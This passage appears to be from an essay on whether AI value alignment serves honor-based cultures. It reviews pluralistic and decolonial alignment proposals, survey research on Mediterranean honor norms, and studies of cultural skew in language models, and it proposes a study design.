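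If a respondent said that men should have more right to a job than women, or that bribery can be justified, PLURAL contains replies defending that position. Agarwal and colleagues did not filter out such values, and they leave it to others to decide what to do with them. The same method could give honor a large share of the training data wherever respondents supported it, including the parts of honor codes that Sommers wants to contain. Pluralistic alignment can thus represent honor without requiring anyone to judge whether it deserves representation.

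### Local norms

In *Decolonial AI Alignment* (2024), IBM researcher Kush Varshney objects to any universal list of values. He argues that colonial rulers replaced the morals of the people they governed with Western ones, and that AI companies now do something similar. His examples include the constitution for Claude, which Anthropic based partly on the Universal Declaration. He quotes Gabriel's warning about imposing a single moral doctrine, although Gabriel regards human rights as a way to avoid doing so.

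His alternative comes from Hindu moral philosophy, which distinguishes norms common to everyone (*sādhāraṇa-dharma*) from norms that depend on a person's situation (*viśeṣa-dharma*). For example, a doctor may believe in telling the truth and still lie to a patient to spare him a shock. Situational norms depend partly on a person's station, reputation, family and relationships, so honor fits more easily into this approach than into any of the others.

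Varshney also describes how to build such a system. A developer would start with an openly available model and train small add-ons, one for each community's norms, which costs far less than retraining the whole model. A controller would then choose among the add-ons to suit the conversation. One might advise an eldest son to demand an apology for an insult to his father, and another might advise a guest to keep quiet. Communities could teach the model through stories as well as rules. This would suit honor, since a poem like *The Battle of Maldon* conveys more about a fair fight than a list of instructions would.

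It is less clear who speaks for the community. Varshney acknowledges the criticism that Hindu society has oppressed people at the bottom of the caste order and that some of its treatises are patriarchal. He replies, quoting another writer, that caste and gender can be separated from the tradition. But a developer who asks village elders for local norms may get a version of the tradition that still includes them. Varshney also calls it paternalistic to worry about models with too few controls, so he offers little help when a particular duty conflicts with the common norm against harm.

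More recent writers share his suspicion of universal codes but are wary of treating cultures as fixed. *Rethinking AI Cultural Alignment* (2025) argues that a static map of cultures is inadequate, partly because people's values change as they use AI. *Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics* (2025) rejects the choice between one global ethics and many separate ones, and proposes that ethics emerges from contact between cultures. On either view, a permanent "honor culture" setting would be a mistake, even if it was accurate at first.

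*Culture in the Code* explains why such a setting would be hard to get right. It uses the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's study of cockfights in Bali, where men bet large sums at even odds on birds that were visibly outmatched. The bets were about loyalty and saving face, but a system that inferred values from behavior might conclude that the men were bad at gambling. The paper concludes that affected communities should have more authority to interpret their own values.

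In *Positive Alignment* (2026), Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, a group that includes researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, also want many centers of oversight instead of one, and want both individuals and communities to be able to decide what an AI system should pursue for them. This leaves a problem when an individual and her community want opposite things.

### The daughter's photo

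Suppose an adult woman posts a photo of herself dancing at a friend's wedding. The photo is lawful and shows nobody else. Her parents and brother say it shames them and ask the platform to remove it.

Under the human rights approach, the photo stays up. The woman has a right to free expression, and posting a picture of herself is not an attack on anyone's honor in the sense of Article 12. If her mother were dancing beside her without her usual headscarf, the mother would have her own privacy claim. The platform should also consider the woman's right to security, because the request may be a sign that she is in danger.

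People behind a veil of ignorance would probably reach the same result, since any of them might turn out to be the daughter and lose control over her image. But they would have to take the family's loss seriously, especially if a younger sister's marriage depended on it. If most citizens voted to give families a veto instead, Gabriel would have to decide whether the veto was an oppressive practice that designers should block.

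The three forms of pluralism do not settle the case, because the platform must either remove the photo or leave it up. An Overton model could describe both views to a human moderator. Someone would have to choose whether a steerable model follows the father or the daughter. If 60 percent of the country favored removal, a distributional model would remove the photo in 60 out of 100 identical cases, so chance would decide each one.

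National averages can also hide the views of the people most affected. Wu and Bodhwani give an example of two equal-sized groups in which 80 percent of one and 20 percent of the other choose the same option. A model that swaps the two groups' figures still gets the overall 50 percent right. If the groups were fathers and daughters, the model would attribute the fathers' views to the daughters and still pass a test based on the national average.

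Sorensen and colleagues discuss another method, which does give a verdict. It treats the people concerned as a jury, scores each option for each of them and combines the scores. Suppose leaving the photo up is worth 2 to each of the three relatives and 9 to the daughter, while removing it is worth 7 to each relative and 1 to her. A designer who maximizes the average would remove the photo, because removal averages 5.5 and leaving it up averages 3.75. A designer who considers only the worst-off person would leave it up, because the lowest score is 2 if it stays and 1 if it is removed. Adding three cousins who side with the parents would strengthen the case for removal under the averaging rule but wouldn't affect the result under the worst-off rule. Zhang and Lu challenge the assumptions behind all such calculations, that human values can be measured on a common scale and that preferences are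 neutral inputs.

Under Varshney's proposal, the result depends on whose norms the developer has put into the add-on. The daughter belongs to both her family's community and her friends'. The photo probably comes down if the family's elders supplied the norms, and stays up if her friends did.

The platform might try to avoid the conflict by forwarding the request to the daughter and letting her decide, perhaps with the option of showing the photo only to friends. This respects her rights and lets the family be heard, and a smaller audience might be enough to protect their standing. But if she deletes the photo an hour later, the platform cannot tell whether she was persuaded or afraid.

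## Do honor cultures exist, and do AI models serve them badly?

Whatever a platform decides about the daughter's photo, it has to assume something about what people in her society value. The honor-ethics objection depends on honor mattering more in some societies than in WEIRD ones, and on AI systems serving those societies badly as a result. Psychologists have good evidence on the first point. There is plenty of evidence on the second for culture in general, but almost none for honor.

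### Honor around the Mediterranean

Vignoles and colleagues ran two surveys to find out whether the label "cultures of honor" fits Mediterranean societies. The first covered 2,942 students in 11 societies. Seven of these were Mediterranean (Spain, Italy, Greece, the Greek Cypriot community, Türkiye, Lebanon and Egypt), and the others were Japan, South Korea, Britain and the United States. The second asked 5,471 adults in the same 11 societies, Canada, Tunisia and the Turkish Cypriot community about honor values.

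The students rated 22 statements on a scale from 1 to 7. Ten were about honor ("People should not allow others to insult their family"), six about face and six about dignity. For each statement, students first gave their own opinion, which measures a personal value, and then estimated how far most people in their society would agree, which measures a perceived norm. They also said how bad they would feel in situations such as damaging their family's reputation. These questions covered four things on which honor can depend, which are family reputation, family authority, sexual propriety and integrity.

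The table shows how strongly each region scored on honor values, with 0 as the average of the five regions.

| Region | Perceived norm, students | Personal value, students | Perceived norm, adults | Personal value, adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle East and North Africa | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Southeast Europe | 0.06 | −0.27 | 0.07 | −0.22 |
| Latin Europe | −0.17 | −0.53 | −0.10 | −0.09 |
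| Anglo-Western | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.29 | −0.29 |
| East Asia | −0.46 | 0.09 | −0.19 | 0.02 |

The Middle Eastern and North African groups came first in every column. Spain and Italy, where anthropologists did some of the classic research on honor, had results similar to those of Britain and the United States. Psychologists had often used Spain as an example of an honor culture, but they tended to compare it with the Netherlands, which scores unusually low on honor. Spain may therefore have seemed more concerned with honor than it would in a wider comparison.

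Perceived norms for dignity and face matched the theory, with dignity highest in the Anglo-Western groups and face highest in East Asia. Personal values matched it less well, since Middle Eastern and North African students endorsed face values most strongly. East Asian students worried about family reputation and sexual propriety at least as much as Middle Eastern students did, so a rumor about a daughter's secret meetings could be as painful in Seoul as in Cairo. Concern about losing one's integrity did not differ measurably between regions, which suggests that honor in the sense of *honestas* is not specific to any region.

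Men and women in the same society gave very similar answers. The one significant difference was that women, more than men, thought the people around them cared about sexual propriety. Honor norms may still treat the sexes differently, since a brother and sister can agree equally strongly with a rule that punishes only the sister.

Vignoles and colleagues conclude that honor plays a role in Mediterranean societies but that calling them "honor cultures" is "oversimplistic." Husain and colleagues' premise still holds in a narrower form. Honor norms are clearly stronger in some places, including Libya's neighbors Egypt and Tunisia, but a designer can't infer a society's norms from its classification as an honor culture.

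The researchers did not preregister the surveys, meaning they did not commit to an analysis before seeing the data. But scores for perceived honor norms correlated at 0.90 across the groups that took part in both surveys, which makes a fluke less likely. The surveys also left out Latin America, sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia and the American South, and the student survey included only members of each country's ethnic majority, so the results can't be used to estimate how much of the world cares about honor.

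### What people want and what they think others want

Southeast Europe is the most interesting case for AI alignment. Greeks and Greek Cypriots rated their societies slightly above the five-region average for honor, but their own support for it was below average. Each column of the table has its own zero point, so the difference between two columns doesn't show how far people misjudge their neighbors. Still, Vignoles and colleagues think people there probably overestimate how much others value honor. They suggest that honor may be contested in the region, perhaps because attitudes are changing.

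Suppose 35 of 100 villagers think a man must demand an apology for a public insult, but the average villager guesses that 65 do. If a developer asks the villagers what they believe and builds a chatbot from their answers, it will usually recommend letting the insult pass. If the developer instead asks what their society expects, the chatbot will usually recommend demanding an apology. In either case, the developer could truthfully claim to have aligned the chatbot with local values.

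Whether to ask people about perceived norms or their own views depends on what the system is for. A man who asks a chatbot how his neighbors will react needs to know about perceived norms, because people who privately don't care about an insult may still gossip about it if they think everyone else cares. Someone drafting a moderation policy for the village has more reason to ask what people themselves want. If the chatbot presents the perceived norm as the villagers' own opinion, it may reinforce any mistaken belief they have about what their neighbors think.

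Perceived norms seem to affect people whether or not they agree with them. In a further analysis of the student data, Vignoles and colleagues examined four psychological tendencies that earlier research had found distinctive of Mediterranean groups. Perceived honor norms statistically explained two of them: feeling emotions such as pride and anger strongly compared with emotions such as closeness and shame, and remembering events as an onlooker would see them. Personal honor values explained none of the regional differences. The analysis compared only 22 groups and can't establish causes, but it fits the idea that honor is a cultural logic people live with even if they reject it.

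Observing behavior would not avoid the problem. Li (2026) points out in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* that people's circumstances can keep them from acting on their values. If the daughter deletes her photo because she is afraid of her brother, a system that learns from her choices will record a preference for modesty.

### Cultural skew in language models

The best recent measurement of what models know about other cultures is *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026). The researchers used a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies had rated how appropriate 15 behaviors, such as flirting or reading a newspaper, are in each of 10 situations. They asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate the average rating in each society.

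The models underestimated the differences between societies. On average, their estimates varied between societies only 43 to 49 percent as much as the real ratings did. The estimates were also a poor guide to which societies were stricter about a given behavior. Their correlation with the survey averages was between 0.23 and 0.33, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

When the researchers named no society, three of the four models gave answers closest to their answers for the United States, and for the fourth the United States came second. But these default answers were not especially close to what Americans had said in the survey. The models seem to default to their own version of American views, which is not very accurate either.

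The models did best on behaviors that people tend to find vulgar, especially kissing and flirting. Honor depends partly on sexual propriety, so models may be more accurate about this part of honor than about the rest, but 15 behaviors are too few to say so with confidence.

Other researchers have found similar patterns. In *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025), models placed nearly all countries close to the middle on six cultural dimensions. *Cross-Cultural Value Alignment Frameworks for Responsible AI Governance* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 20 Chinese and Western models. It reports that the Western models had a persistent American bias and that neither group performed well across cultures.

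Models do not always favor individualism. Liu and colleagues cite a study by Yuan and colleagues in which models chose truth over loyalty in 93 percent of dilemmas but put the community before the individual in 72 percent. A family that expects its members to protect its name would worry about the first result but might find the second reassuring.

Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, looked at language instead of nationality. They tested 13 publicly downloadable models, with 2 to 70 billion parameters, in six languages. In one dataset, native speakers of each language had judged moral dilemmas written in that language. The models' agreement with those judgments, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. The best model's reasoning was most often utilitarian in every language except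 Hindi, where duty was more prominent.

The low scores in Arabic and Hindi could mean that the models apply foreign morals, that they are worse at those languages, or both. Language is also a poor stand-in for culture, as *Culture is Everywhere* (2025) argues, because many cultures can share a language and one culture can use several. For example, the Lebanese participants in Vignoles and colleagues' surveys answered in English. Eriksson and colleagues found the same problem with Algeria and Saudi Arabia, where people had filled in the same Arabic questionnaire. None of the four models reproduced the difference between the two countries, whether the researchers asked in English or Arabic.

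An early version of GPT-3 already showed an American slant in 2021. When Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues asked it that year to summarize Australia's firearms policy, it described the policy as a threat to liberty (*The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent*, 2026).

### Evidence about honor itself

All these studies measure everyday norms, broad cultural dimensions or general moral judgments. No published study seems to test directly whether language models understand honor or serve people who value it.

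The closest evidence is a collection of dispute dialogues that Hale, Rakshit and colleagues describe in *KODIS* (2025). In it, 4,061 participants from more than 75 countries each played the buyer or the seller in a dispute over a basketball jersey. The buyer wanted the jersey for a sick nephew and believes the seller sent the wrong one, while the seller insists the order was correct and all sales are final. Each has learned that the other posted a bad review. They can bargain over the refund, the two reviews and an apology, so reputation is at stake as well as money.

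KODIS measures honor, face and dignity norms. Before the dispute, participants thought about their own culture and rated 18 statements, such as "People must always be ready to defend their honor." Hale and colleagues grouped countries by their scores, which put Turkey with Greece, Mexico and Poland, and Italy with France and Portugal. This agrees with Vignoles and colleagues' finding that Italy differs from the eastern Mediterranean.

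Participants argued with GPT-4 if nobody was available to play the other side within seven minutes. Researchers could use the roughly 750 disputes that resulted to check whether people who score high on honor got on worse with the model, but Hale and colleagues' published analysis covers only disputes between humans. Also, two-thirds of the disputes with GPT-4 involved Americans, and Turkey is the only country in the groupings from the region where Vignoles and colleagues found the strongest honor norms.

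One result does hint at a problem. Hale and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the emotions in each message, then used disputes between Americans to fit a formula that predicts a person's satisfaction with the outcome from those ratings. The formula explained about 24 percent of the variation in satisfaction among other Americans, but only 14 percent among Mexicans and 5 percent among South Africans. A company that used such a tool to spot angry customers would probably miss more of them in Johannesburg than in Chicago. But Hale and colleagues can't tell whether GPT-4o misreads emotions in other countries or emotions relate differently to satisfaction there, and they didn't test whether honor explains the gap.

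### Which findings hold up

Even the evidence of general skew may depend on how researchers question the models. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested three assumptions behind surveys of models' cultural values, using GPT-4o and four other models.

The first assumption is that a model's answers are stable. Khan and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for a number instead of words. These trivial changes often shifted the answers by more than the typical difference between countries. They also retested a finding that GPT-4o values lives in some countries more than in others. The original experiment had required the model to choose. When Khan and colleagues let GPT-4o say that it had no preference, it did so every time.

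They also tested whether a model that matches a culture on a few issues will match it on others. They sorted 65 countries into groups by six cultural dimensions, then tried to reproduce the groups from only one or two. The results were hardly better than chance for both the models' answers and human data.

Finally, they asked models to answer as people from particular countries would. On average, the models' answers were about six times as far from the human answers as different countries' answers were from one another. Better prompts reduced this to about twice. People in Brazil would still have been a better guide to what Jordanians think than a model answering as a Jordanian.

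Khan and colleagues recommend that researchers preregister such tests and let others try to overturn the results, rather than abandon the tests. Before testing three of their four models, Eriksson and colleagues preregistered their prediction that models would understate cultural differences. They also varied the question and the rating scale, and the models still understated the differences in all 12 combinations of model and prompt. Asking in local languages narrowed the gap but didn't close it for any model. This finding therefore holds up well against the critique.

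The finding that the models' answers only weakly match which societies are stricter is also fairly secure, although about 70 percent of the survey respondents were students. The American default is less certain because Eriksson and colleagues tested it with only one version of the question. Farid and colleagues found that models do best in English on most of their datasets, but on one of Chinese origin the models did slightly better in Russian. That would be odd if cultural distance alone explained the scores.

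None of these findings can be extended to honor, however. If a model's answers on one or two cultural dimensions predict its answers on the others so poorly, its answer about flirting on a bus is weak evidence of how it would advise a man whose father has been called a liar.

### A direct test

A direct test would have to separate bad service to people who value honor from bad service to people outside the West. Researchers could do this by recruiting people with high and low honor scores within each country, for example in Egypt, Türkiye, Spain, the United States, Japan, Mexico and Nigeria. Participants would report both their own values and the norms they perceive in their society. They would also answer the questions about face and dignity, so that researchers could check whether honor, rather than face or dignity, explains any difference in service.

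Each participant would then ask a model for advice on two versions of the same problem. In the plain version, a builder keeps a deposit he should return. In the other version, he also calls the customer's father a liar in front of the neighbors. Participants would rate from 1 to 7 how well the advice dealt with what was at stake, without knowing whether it came from a model or a person in their own country.

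Here is what the models' average ratings might look like.

| Participants | Plain version | Version with the insult | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low honor scores | 5.5 | 5.3 | 0.2 |
| High honor scores | 5.0 | 3.9 | 1.1 |

The high scorers are 0.5 points less satisfied even with the plain version, possibly for reasons other than honor. The insult widens the gap to 1.4 points. Only the additional 0.9 points support the honor-ethics objection, provided that advice from local people doesn't show the same pattern.

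To meet Khan and colleagues' criticisms, the researchers would preregister this comparison and repeat it with several wordings, with and without naming the country, and in more than one language per country. They would also need separate problems about family reputation, family authority, sexual propriety and integrity, since a model might handle one well and another badly. In a second stage, they could repeat the jersey dispute with current models and enough participants from the Middle East and North Africa. *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue* (2025) offers a way to compare the models with human disputants on language, expressed emotion and strategy.

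Satisfaction can't be the only measure, because some participants might give 7 out of 7 to advice to beat up the builder. A separate panel, including women from the same communities and people who work with victims of family violence, would judge whether the advice puts anyone in danger. If the gap were 0.5 points both with and without the insult, the models would still be serving these users worse than others, but neglect of honor would not explain the gap.
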